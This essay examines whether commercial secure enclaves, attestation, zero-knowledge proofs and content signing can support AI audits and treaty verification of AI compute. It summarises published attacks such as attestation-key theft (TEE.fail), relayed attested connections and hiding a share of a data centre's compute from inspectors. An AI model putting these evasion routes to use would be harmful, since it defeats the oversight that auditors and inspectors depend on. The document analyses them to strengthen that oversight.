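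### AI companies become customers

Nvidia brought confidential computing to GPUs in 2023 with the H100, part of its Hopper generation of chips. It kept the feature in the next generation, Blackwell, and calls the version in Rubin, its newest generation, the third.

One reason to buy hardware with secure enclaves is that AI companies want to sell models to customers who insist on running them on their own premises. A hospital may refuse to send patient records to an outside service, while the model's owner may fear that hospital staff or an intruder will copy the weights. With an enclave, neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. Nvidia cites the speech company Deepgram, which uses enclaves to protect both its models and its customers' recordings, and Dell's work with SpaceXAI on protecting model weights. These companies have commercial reasons to stop theft, but the same protection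 helps keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them.

Consumer privacy is another reason companies have paid for secure enclaves. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone and is supposed to prevent even Apple from reading them. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. Apple publishes every production version of the server software in a public log, and customers' devices connect only to servers whose software matches the log.

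Apple announced in June 2026 that Private Cloud Compute would expand to Google's cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware protection: Nvidia's confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX on the CPUs, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple is the sort of customer that safety users should hope for, because it sells to a huge number of people and has staked part of its reputation on letting outsiders check its servers.

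Meta has built a private AI service for WhatsApp, and Google has one that also uses enclaves on its own AI chips. Gloria Z wrote about these services during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and sees them as a possible foundation for regulation. An auditor would request a signed report from the server and compare it with what the company has published, which is almost the same check that the app on a user's phone makes. The protected software could also run safety filters and keep a tamper-evident log of how much computing it had done, without any human seeing users' conversations.

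If that works, it changes what the theory predicts for this feature. Apple, Meta and Google think privacy-conscious consumers want to be able to check from outside what software a server is running. If only auditors and inspectors wanted this, almost nobody would pay for it. But a privacy customer wants proof that the server keeps no records, and may not welcome a version that keeps even limited records for a regulator.

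### Protecting several chips at once

The largest AI models do not fit on one GPU, so an enclave that covers a single chip is of limited use for auditing them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) calls this the technology's central limitation and says that GPU enclaves do not yet support work across several chips. That statement relies on an older source and was already out of date when the paper was published.

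| Nvidia generation | Most GPUs in one enclave | Traffic between the GPUs | Who has shown it working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8, in a special mode | Not encrypted | Nvidia |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 | Encrypted | Nvidia and outside testers |
| Rubin (72-GPU rack) | 72 | Encrypted | Nvidia only, in the sources used here |

Support for enclaves that span several GPUs arrived in stages. In 2025, Gu and colleagues had eight H100 GPUs in their test machine but could use only one in an enclave. Nvidia then released a mode that puts eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches connecting them into one confidential virtual machine. Nvidia said in its announcement that it left out encryption between the GPUs to improve performance.

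Blackwell chips have circuits for encrypting this traffic at close to full speed, but the software came later. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer complained that the connection between GPUs disappeared in confidential mode and was told to wait for an upcoming release. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver. An auditor may therefore have to wait for software before using a feature listed on a chip's specification sheet.

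By June 2026, confidential computing worked on machines with several GPUs. Intel (2026) documents a service that checks signed reports from up to eight H100 or B200 GPUs in one request. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used eight B200s in confidential mode to train models and answer queries. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, divided a B300 machine between two customers with two GPUs each, and each customer could see only its own pair. A software bug kept Yin and Wang from testing all eight GPUs together. They also found that customers cannot yet verify the software that controls the switches.

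Nvidia's Rubin rack goes further, joining 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one protected unit. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this for an entire rack. But the April paper is right that the biggest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, and none of these products protects a whole training cluster as one enclave. Eight or 72 GPUs should often be enough for audits of finished models, though.

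### How much speed it costs

Adoption of secure enclaves depends heavily on their overhead, because a company that loses a third of its computing power to an enclave will probably switch it off. Published figures for this overhead vary widely.

| Test | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | Up to eight B200s | About 1–3% |
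| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang, default settings | One B300 | 13–27% |
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

The figures in the first five rows come from researchers outside Nvidia, although Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang work for Phala, and both companies have their own interest in confidential computing. Nvidia's figures are in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which advertises up to 98% of normal performance. In many of Nvidia's own tests, the loss was well over 2%.

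Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's calculations. Yin and Wang measured a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed on the type of arithmetic that language models mostly use. The delay comes from the encrypted link between the main processor and the GPU. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each instruction sent across the link took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One popular program for running language models sent about 185 instructions for each step of generating text. That adds about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds) to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds, and the model produced a third less text per second.

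Sending the instructions in one bundle avoids most of this slowdown. In a simplified test, bundling cut the time for a confidential step from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal. Yin and Wang attribute more of the slowdown to small pieces of data queuing for the link, and they recovered 57% of the lost speed in one case by changing one setting. They also cut the time to load a large model into the GPU from 287 seconds to about 8, which would help an auditor who has to start a fresh enclave for every test.

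So the large losses mostly come from software written for unprotected chips. Nvidia is helping to adapt the main open-source programs, which makes sense now that its customers run chatbots in enclaves. Auditors will get the improvements for free. Better software may help training less, because Asad and Grunseid trace the 10–13% loss there to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Faster chips could also increase the losses. The same work lost about 10% on a cheaper Blackwell GPU and 26% on the B300, because the B300 finishes its calculations sooner and then waits for the link.

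### Audits on rented enclaves

The two safety pilots so far used only one GPU or very little data. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined held a rehearsal in 2024. Neither side put anything confidential at risk, but the rehearsal showed which security features were still missing. AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the first to involve real secrets.

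A cloud enclave protects a customer from the cloud provider, but Trask and colleagues also had to protect an audit's two customers, the company and the auditor, from each other. If both could read all the code, they would only have to agree on it, check the enclave's signed report and send in their secrets. But a company's code for running its model contains trade secrets, and an auditor's grading code may too.

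The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, a hidden passage could multiply two tables of numbers but could not open a network connection. Each side can also give the other a dummy model or dummy questions to use while developing code. Nothing runs until both sides have approved it, and they decide beforehand who will receive the results. One side rents the machine, so it can switch the enclave off, but it has no other privilege.

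In the Gemini test, the approved list did not cover the proprietary code that Google could not remove. AVERI also could not build an identical copy of the operating system from its public source code, because each build includes private signing keys.

Trask and colleagues do not publish Gemini's scores or the cost of the test. They took their overhead figure of less than 5% from Nvidia rather than measuring it themselves, though it is close to what Chrapek and colleagues found on the same type of chip. The paper is therefore evidence that the procedure works with a commercial model, but it does not show how safe that model is. The researchers think the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

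MLCommons, which supplied AVERI's questions, also runs MedPerf, a health research project that had already tested encrypted medical-imaging models on the same Google service. Trask and colleagues next plan to run AI audits on clusters of H100s and B200s, because one H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory and the leading models need far more.

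## Why do commercial enclaves fall short of what AI safety needs?

Google had agreed to AVERI's test and had little reason to sabotage it, but a treaty inspector might have to rely on an enclave in a building that belongs to a government trying to cheat. An enclave's threat model lists the attackers and attacks it is designed to withstand, and chipmakers wrote the threat models of today's enclaves mainly for cloud customers.

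### The cloud customer and the treaty inspector

AMD (2020) described the threat model for SEV-SNP, its technology for protecting whole virtual machines. The customer has to trust AMD's chip and the software inside the protected virtual machine. Everything else on the server, including the hypervisor and other customers' virtual machines, may be malicious and may collude. This threat model is stricter than those for AMD's earlier versions, which assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious.

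AMD acknowledged that the operator can always refuse to run a protected machine and that some attacks that work by watching a program's behaviour remain possible. It also left out protection against tampering with the memory of a running server, because it considered such attacks "very complex" and thought they needed a lot of local access and resources.

These exclusions make sense given what AMD's buyers worry about. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about SEV-SNP, mentions bugs in the provider's software, a malicious insider, other tenants, and crash files that happen to contain private data. On three benchmarks, protection against these dangers slowed a server by only about 2–4%.

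A treaty inspector faces a much more powerful opponent. The right-hand column of the table below largely follows Gloria Z's description of a state that wants to train AI in secret.

| | Cloud customer | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Main adversary | A curious administrator, an intruder or another tenant | A state that wants to hide forbidden AI work |
| Who controls the building | A cloud company that wants to keep its customers | The adversary |
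| Physical access to the machine | Brief and risky, for a rogue employee | Unlimited, perhaps from before the inspectors arrive |
| Influence over the chipmaker | Assumed to be none | Possible, through pressure or secret cooperation |
| If the operator switches the enclave off | The customer loses service and can go elsewhere | The inspector loses evidence |
| What needs checking | The customer's own program | Everything the chips are doing |

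Many safety users have needs closer to the cloud customer's. An AI company that wants to keep remote hackers away from its model weights has much the same worries as a bank, so a commercial enclave suits it fairly well. Auditors fall in between. The company they are examining may also run the machine, but that company usually has a reputation to lose and has often volunteered for the test.

### The TEE.fail attacks

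In October 2025, researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had defeated Intel's and AMD's current enclaves. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that a hobbyist could buy it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The researchers needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The server's owner has both, though an intruder might manage only one.

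The researchers obtained an attestation key from an Intel-based machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. Anyone with such a key can sign a report that makes an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. This also undermined Nvidia's protection, because a GPU in confidential mode relies on an enclave on the main processor. The researchers ran AI workloads with no protection and still passed Nvidia's check. They could also present a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own GPU.

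A forged report is worse for an inspector than a leak, because an inspector who accepts one believes that a data centre is obeying the rules when it isn't. A leak from a bank's enclave, by comparison, exposes some of the bank's secrets.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both chipmakers consider attacks requiring physical access outside their products' threat models. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to an earlier statement of this position and leaves it unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. AMD's original reasons look weaker now that an attack takes only $1,000, though the attacker still needs physical access to the machine.

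In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier replies to this defence that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Ryan Hurst, the security practitioner behind Unmitigated Risk, points to a gap between engineering and marketing. Enclaves are sold on the promise that even the cloud provider cannot see a customer's data, but cloud providers have physical access to every server they run.

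Schneier has a point about how companies sell enclaves, but the chipmakers' choice to focus on software attacks is reasonable for most of their buyers. A rogue employee would have to get past cameras and locked cages, and a large cloud company caught opening its customers' machines would put its whole business at risk. Someone who breaks in through software can attack thousands of servers from another continent, so a bank would probably rather have its chipmaker work on preventing that.

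Some commercial customers do have the same problem as an inspector. Many blockchain networks let strangers join with their own hardware, wherever it is, as long as it presents a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain's ecosystem that processes millions of dollars a month, could trade ahead of its users without being caught.

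After the researchers disclosed their findings, several blockchain projects began checking that the hardware was in a trusted cloud company's data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. This may work well for a blockchain, but it again requires trust in the operator, which enclaves were meant to make unnecessary. A treaty inspector could do the same only if the chips were kept where the inspected state could not tamper with them. Better encryption will require new chips, because Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

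### Why chipmakers choose speed

Intel faced a choice between speed and security when it moved SGX from PCs to servers. According to *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021), Intel's engineers wanted existing programs to keep working, but customers might now protect far more memory than before. The old defence against tampering slowed programs down and used memory, so the engineers looked for ways to shrink it.

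According to the 2025 survey *TEE-based Key-Value Stores*, the PC version protected up to 128 megabytes against both spying and tampering, even by someone with physical access. The server version protects up to 512 gigabytes, about 4,000 times as much, but no longer defends against physical tampering. Chuang and colleagues trace a basic weakness of today's server enclaves to that change. The film studios, whose adversary was the PC's owner, therefore got protection closer to what a treaty inspector needs than the banks did.

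Baker and colleagues warned about on-chip security in July 2025, three months before the TEE.fail announcement. One of the 18 experts they interviewed said it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. Fixing a flaw can also delay a product. These problems are especially bad for AI chips because the same chip does the AI work and checks it, so improving the check may mean redesigning or delaying the whole chip.

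Baker and colleagues also found that chipmakers rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Intel's own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities the company reported discovering in 2024, and Nvidia had no scheme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Where such rewards exist, they seldom exceed $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. Egan (2025), in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, observes that chip and cloud companies are designing protections for AI with limited input from the wider security community.

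Outsiders do test these products, as the TEE.fail researchers did, but often only after customers have bought them. By then it may be too late for a repair, because companies can update some of the software built into a chip but usually can't change its circuits. Hurst describes how the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, an Intel consumer chip, in March 2026. The key depends on fuses in the chip, so no update can replace it. Nobody had shown the same attack on current server chips.

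Replacing flawed AI chips would be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost at $120 billion, based on the roughly 4 million data centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023 at $30,000 each. Nvidia's sales have grown a lot since, so the cost would now be higher. But data centres replace their chips every few years anyway, and a treaty with a long enough timetable could take advantage of those routine replacements.

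There is also some encouraging evidence that a company can make its hardware much harder to break if it has a strong enough reason to. Baker and colleagues mention that people could easily bypass the iPhone's software restrictions in the early to mid-2010s, whereas publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

Few companies have such a reason. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2020) argue in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* that the main obstacle is economic, because security makes a chip slower, larger or more power-hungry, and everybody would like somebody else to bear that burden. Buyers can measure a chip's speed but find it hard to judge its security, so they won't pay extra for a safer chip. If an attack succeeds, the customer suffers much more of the damage than the chipmaker.

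Competition can make this worse. In a made-up example, two chipmakers each earn 10 a year, and each would earn 12 if both added a protection that slowed their chips slightly. If only one adds it, buyers move to the faster chip, so the company with the protection earns 6 and its rival earns 14. Each company therefore earns more by leaving the protection out, whether its rival adds it (14 rather than 12) or not (10 rather than 6). A promise from the rival would not change this, so the companies would need a rule that binds both.

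The market does sometimes fix a flaw. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit shortcuts processors take to run faster. Meltdown affected Intel but not AMD, the other main maker of PC and server processors. It was widely reported, so customers knew they had a safer alternative, and Intel announced chips with a built-in fix that year. Spectre affected the whole industry and had no easy remedy. Hastings and Sethumadhavan still considered it unsolved in 2020.

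TEE.fail looks more like Spectre than Meltdown because, despite the attention it got, a worried customer gains little by switching between Intel and AMD, and buying Nvidia's GPUs doesn't avoid the problem either. So competition probably won't do much to produce a fix, and Intel's and AMD's responses so far are consistent with that.

But buyers may also not want the protection. Hastings, Chilton and Sethumadhavan, in *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?*, point out that designers can measure how much a security feature slows a device, but not whether the protection is worth the slowdown to the user. Hastings (2023), in *The Economics of Hardware Security*, describes experiments that slowed down people's devices. The average user valued a 10% loss of performance at about $2 a day, or $730 a year. Suppose a defence against physical attack caused the same slowdown, and one user in 10,000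 would otherwise suffer such an attack each year. The average attack would then have to do $7.3 million of damage before the defence was worth buying. The attack rate is invented, and cloud companies value speed differently from people at home, but a fully informed buyer could easily decide against the defence.

This is a bigger problem for AI safety than buyers' ignorance. Better labels and independent testing could help customers who want secure chips and can't recognise them, but not customers who understand the risk of physical attack and correctly decide they don't need protection from it. The theory of spillovers predicts this lack of demand for features that mainly safety users want. Blockchain projects also want these features, but they have not yet persuaded Intel or AMD to change their position.

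### Can safety users rely on a commercial product?

Gloria Z is nevertheless optimistic about commercial demand. Governments will struggle to force AI companies to make their systems easy to inspect, especially at short notice, so it would help if the companies could make money by doing it. Private AI services let them do that. A company that promises not to read its users' conversations has to let outsiders check its software without giving away its trade secrets, and has to extend the protection across several chips. Inspectors need the same problems solved. If companies solve them for paying customers, inspectors can work through a checklist using systems that already exist.

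Gloria Z accepts that enclaves have many security flaws but thinks they can be fixed. Engineers can keep finding and repairing the easiest ones, and AI that is good at hacking will speed up the search but also raise the standard enclaves have to meet.

Hurst is more pessimistic because of what happened to earlier security products. Companies build something for one threat model, then reuse it under another because it already exists and a purpose-built replacement would take years. Text messages, for instance, were meant for conversation, but banks and websites used them to send login codes because every phone could receive them. This assumed that the phone network was trustworthy, but criminals learned to take over other people's numbers. The US standards agency NIST has since advised against the practice, but it is still widespread.

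In Hurst's view, enclaves have followed the same course. SGX was designed for a PC with one user, but cloud companies put it on servers where strangers share a processor. Those strangers can infer information from how the processor behaves, even when they can't read the protected memory. Intel's TDX was designed for the cloud and still has this weakness. Hurst cites a 2026 study, TDXRay, in which researchers from UC San Diego, the German centre CISPA and Google reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word without breaking any encryption. An auditor's secret test questions are also prompts, so the finding matters for confidential audits too.

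Hurst lists five assumptions that held when these products were new and fail in the cloud:

- The attacker does not share a processor with the victim.
- The machine's owner is not the attacker.
- Nobody can get at the keys built into the hardware.
- Somebody else will take care of checking attestation reports.
- Nobody will notice the cost in speed.

The second assumption doesn't fit Hurst's account of SGX, in which the PC's owner was the attacker. A better explanation is that the owner had little to gain, since breaking one PC's enclave only gave them access to a film. Breaking a server's enclave could yield an AI model worth billions of dollars or hide a treaty violation. Intel had also removed some of SGX's physical protection by the time it reached servers.

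One example also supports Gloria Z.'s argument. Companies extended SSL, the encryption designed for web browsing, to email, connected devices and much else, and Hurst counts this among the failures of reuse. Yet the industry spent two decades repairing SSL, with a good deal of success. Reuse can turn out well if somebody keeps paying for repairs, and practically every business on the internet had a reason to want SSL fixed.

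Hurst and Gloria Z both think that enclaves are useful today and that checking a server's software is better than trusting its operator. Both see the keys built into the hardware as a weak point, although Hurst worries that attackers can extract them and Gloria Z worries that whoever makes or certifies them could forge reports. Neither would rely on current products alone against a well-resourced attacker who has the machine. They disagree about whether engineers can fix the flaws over time or whether the flaws result from the basic design.

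Gloria Z's argument is strongest for software. Apple and Meta have to make their private AI services checkable to keep their promises to users, and the methods they develop should carry over to inspections. For the chip, Hurst's account fits the evidence better, because chipmakers responded to TEE.fail by saying their products aren't meant to resist such attacks. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its service withstand extreme adversaries. A state might not need a clever attack, since companies may neglect updates or skip checks that their ordinary customers never ask about.

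### One honest enclave among many

Even a perfect enclave would not show an inspector everything a data centre is running, a problem Gloria Z calls the gaping hole in the plan. An attestation report describes one protected virtual machine. The hypervisor on the same server can start a second virtual machine that runs a different model with no monitoring, and neither can detect what the other is doing. Every report the inspector receives could therefore be true while part of the data centre is used for something forbidden.

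Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose owner hides 1% of the capacity. The 100 hidden GPUs can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second in total. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. If the hidden GPUs ran at full speed the whole time, they would reach it in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100. At half speed, they would need about 231 days.

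By the same arithmetic, hidden work must average less than 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, the output of about 32 GPUs, to stay under the threshold for a whole year. An inspector would therefore have to account for around 99.7% of the data centre's capacity. In a data centre ten times as large, the hidden share could be only a tenth of that.

Commercial demand is unlikely to close this gap. A bank wants to know that its own program is running safely. It doesn't need a record of what other customers on the server are doing, and those customers would probably object to one. Cloud companies measure usage for billing, but under a treaty the cloud company may be the one under inspection.

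Baker and colleagues think chips themselves could in principle keep a complete record of the jobs they run. Each chip would accept only approved system software, which would sign a certificate for every job and not let the operator skip any. This restriction would have to be permanent, or at least impossible to disable without leaving a trace, but cloud companies and their customers want to choose when to use confidential mode.

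Inspectors could also compare the declared work with the data centre's electricity use and network traffic, or rerun jobs chosen at random. They could demand a quick calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. To cheat, an operator would have to make all of these signals agree. Detailed counts of a chip's activity can reveal the secrets of the program it is running. Measurements from outside the chip are less likely to do so, but they are also less precise. Baker and colleagues think these outside measurements suit agreements under which a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much, but in Gloria Z's example even a third of one percent matters.

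## Who drives cryptographic attestation and proof?

Auditors who use enclaves rely on attestation today, and zero-knowledge proofs may eventually give them an alternative that doesn't depend on a chipmaker's honesty. Businesses with laptops and rented servers paid for most of the work on attestation, and blockchain projects have paid for most of the recent work on making zero-knowledge proofs fast. Both technologies rely on public cryptographic standards, and in late 2026 AI companies found new reasons to worry about those standards.

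### How a machine reports what it is running

Attestation starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one.

A computer runs several programs in turn when it starts, and each one hashes the next before handing over control. Engineers call these fingerprints measurements. The security chip folds each measurement into a running record:

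new record = hash(old record followed by new measurement)

Software can add to this record but can't set it to an arbitrary value or undo an entry without restarting the machine.

To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the record, which stops the machine from reusing an old report. The verifier uses a certificate from the chipmaker to confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature, then compares the record with the value that approved software would give.

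In a toy version small enough to do by hand, measurements are numbers from 0 to 99 and the record starts at 0. Instead of using a real hash, the chip multiplies the old record by 7, adds the new measurement and keeps the last two digits.

| Stage | Approved measurement | Approved record | Measurement after tampering | Record after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
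| Boot loader | 17 | 11 | 58 | 52 |
| Operating system | 85 | 62 | 85 | 49 |

With approved software, the second step gives 7 × 42 + 17 = 311, which leaves 11, and the third gives 7 × 11 + 85 = 162, which leaves 62. If an attacker changes one byte of the boot loader, its measurement changes from 17 to 58. The operating system is the same, but the final record is now 49 instead of 62, so the verifier rejects the machine.

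The altered boot loader measures the operating system, so it could also report a false measurement. Reporting 98 instead of 85 would return the record to 62. This works only in the toy example, because finding such a number with SHA-256, a standard hash function, would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Nothing measures the first program in the chain, so the manufacturer has to store that program where attackers can't change it. A correct record also doesn't protect against bugs in the approved software.

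### From laptops to the cloud

Business computers were the first big market. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body formed in 2003, standardised the trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that keeps these records and signs them. Its designers wanted to catch malicious software that loads before the operating system, where antivirus programs can't detect it.

Disk encryption gave the TPM chip an everyday use. Microsoft's BitLocker, released in 2006, has the TPM lock the disk's encryption key and release it only if the record of the current startup matches the one from an earlier, healthy startup. A thief who tampers with a stolen laptop's boot loader therefore doesn't get the key.

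This put TPMs into millions of machines, but BitLocker needs much less from attestation than an audit does. It only checks a computer's startup measurements against earlier ones from the same machine. No outsider needs to know what those measurements should be, so the laptop market gave manufacturers little reason to publish them.

Cloud customers need to know a server's correct record because they want to check machines they have never touched. That record depends on the versions of the server's firmware, boot loader and operating system. If 20, 10 and 50 versions of these are acceptable, there are 10,000 acceptable records. The verifier can instead ask for the list of individual measurements and recompute the record from it, which requires only 80 expected values (20 + 10 + 50), but somebody still has to publish those values and add to them with every update.

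Few vendors publish signed lists of values with each release, and this dull work is most of what's missing. A common format for these lists had reached its ninth draft by December 2025 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. There is demand, since 84% of IT leaders in an IDC survey named validating attestation as a top challenge. But most of the benefit would go to people other than the vendor.

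Some products avoid the difficulty. An Amazon enclave starts from a single image and has a single expected measurement, which probably made the *Attestable Audits* prototype easier to build. Apple publishes its server software because its customers' phones check it. But an auditor examining an ordinary AI company's servers would have to rely on that company for many of the expected measurements.

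### A few companies' keys

The signature check has a different weakness because the verifier has to trust Intel, AMD, Nvidia or another chipmaker to certify only genuine chips and keep the keys safe. TEE.fail showed that a single stolen key is enough to forge reports. Chipmakers can also be slow to withdraw their approval. SGX.Fail, a 2022 research project, found that machines still passed as trusted months after researchers had disclosed their flaws.

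Intel's service for checking signed reports is independent of the cloud companies, which helps customers who distrust their cloud company but not those who distrust Intel. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a second endorsement, from the organisation that runs the machine, so that a key stolen from a chip elsewhere can't be used to impersonate a server in a bank's data centre. This could work well for the bank but would do little for a treaty inspector, since the organisation giving the endorsement might be the one cheating.

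European governments may be better allies for the inspector. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes confidential computing as a key technology for Europe's plans to run its own clouds. It also reports that researchers and regulators, including Germany's cybersecurity agency, question whether the technology can provide independence while customers must still trust the hardware manufacturer. A government that wants to rely less on American chipmakers has a reason to pay for alternatives that inspectors could use too.

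### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A report with the right record and a valid signature can still mislead a client that sends its data somewhere other than the enclave the report describes. Most secure internet connections use a protocol called TLS, in which a website proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an enclave's signed report, so the client should be able to check both the website's identity and the software running there.

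Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two designs, one of them from Intel, that send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate. With either design, a client could confirm that it had reached a genuine enclave but not whose enclave it was, so an attacker could divert the connection to a different server.

A related problem drew wide attention in July 2026. In *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying a report to a connection while the two sides are still setting it up. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. All seven allowed a relay, in which the client accepts a report from one machine while communicating with another. In an audit, the auditor could check a genuine enclave and then send the secret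 test questions to someone else's computer.

The affected products include Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp. *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, 2026) stresses that an attacker doesn't need physical access. It also compares the flaw's official severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with the highest score among the other enclave flaws on the list, 5.9. The comparison is a little unfair, because TEE.fail, which Intel and AMD consider out of scope, has no score.

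*TEE Anchor* treats relays as a less serious threat. It argues that robust designs tie the report to details such as the server's certificate, and that under its assumptions an attacker would need physical access to get around this. But Sardar and colleagues tested designs that use the server's public key, and those failed too. The disagreement is therefore largely about which secrets an attacker can plausibly obtain.

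The repair is also uncertain. Sardar and colleagues propose a method that ties the report to the keys used to set up the connection, but not to the key that later encrypts the data. They suspect that no method can tie the report to that later key during the setup alone. One alternative is to attest after the setup. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a system that works with existing applications and holds back the client's sensitive data until attestation succeeds.

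The industry reacted faster than it did to TEE.fail. The researchers notified the first vendor in October 2025, and a public vulnerability record appeared in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its flawed implementation, a proposed internet standard was withdrawn, and Edgeless issued a warning. Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's service as vulnerable in August. But the companies sell these connections to customers who care about privacy, and fixing them takes new software rather than new chips, so auditors can reasonably expect others to pay for the work.

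### Proofs without a chipmaker

A zero-knowledge proof could let an AI company show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights or needing a special chip.

Checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Multiplying A and B directly takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion. A verifier can instead pick a random list *r* of 4,096 numbers and check that A × (B × *r*) equals C × *r*, which takes 3 × 4,096² multiplications, or about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long as the numbers in *r* are drawn from a large enough range.

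This simple check shows the verifier the tables, which may contain the weights. To hide them, the company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then expresses the model's calculation as a long list of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them by answering random challenges it couldn't have predicted. If a model with the same commitment has passed an auditor's tests, users can confirm that they are getting that model.

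Producing the proof takes the company much more computation than the original calculation did, because it has to do cryptographic work for nearly every step. The extra computation is easier to justify for a blockchain than for an audit, because every computer in a blockchain network normally repeats every transaction to check it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 computers would each spend one second on a batch of transactions, or 10,000 seconds in all. If one computer instead spends 1,000 seconds producing a proof and the others check it in a hundredth of a second each, the total falls to about 1,100 seconds. An AI audit may have only one verifier, who could rerun a calculation of the same size in one second if secrecy weren't an issue.

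Blockchain projects therefore have strong reasons to fund faster proofs, and their funding has produced large speedups. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest blockchains, reported in December 2025 that the time to prove a block of transactions had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds in about a year.

Proofs for language models are less mature. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented zkLLM, which could prove a full pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Running the model on the 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of text used in the tests takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which the same graphics processor could finish in roughly a third of a second at half its top speed. The proof therefore took roughly 2,000 to 3,000 times as long as the calculation. The field moves fast, so newer systems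 should do better. But if proving time grew in proportion to the model's size, the 2024 method would need about 19 hours for a model with a trillion parameters.

Some of the work on cryptographic proofs that the blockchain industry funds will not carry over to AI. Transactions use exact whole numbers, while language models use rounded decimals and functions that are awkward to turn into equations. Somebody has to adapt the methods, and blockchain users gain little from that. Claims about training are even harder to prove, because training repeats the calculation over enormous amounts of data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms that a treaty would need.

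### Signed photographs

Camera makers and publishers have driven a different use of signed records, showing where a picture came from. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021, and Leica released the first camera with its standard built in in 2023. The camera signs a hash of the picture, and editing software adds a signed entry for each change. News organisations want these records to protect their reputations, and camera makers want to sell to news organisations. AI companies such as OpenAI use the same standard to label generated images, so those who use it for AI safety got a labelling system that others mostly paid for. The standard does little to stop people determined to deceive, because anyone can strip the record from a file and most genuine pictures have never had one. The keys are a weak point here too. In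 September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image made elsewhere.

### The standards underneath

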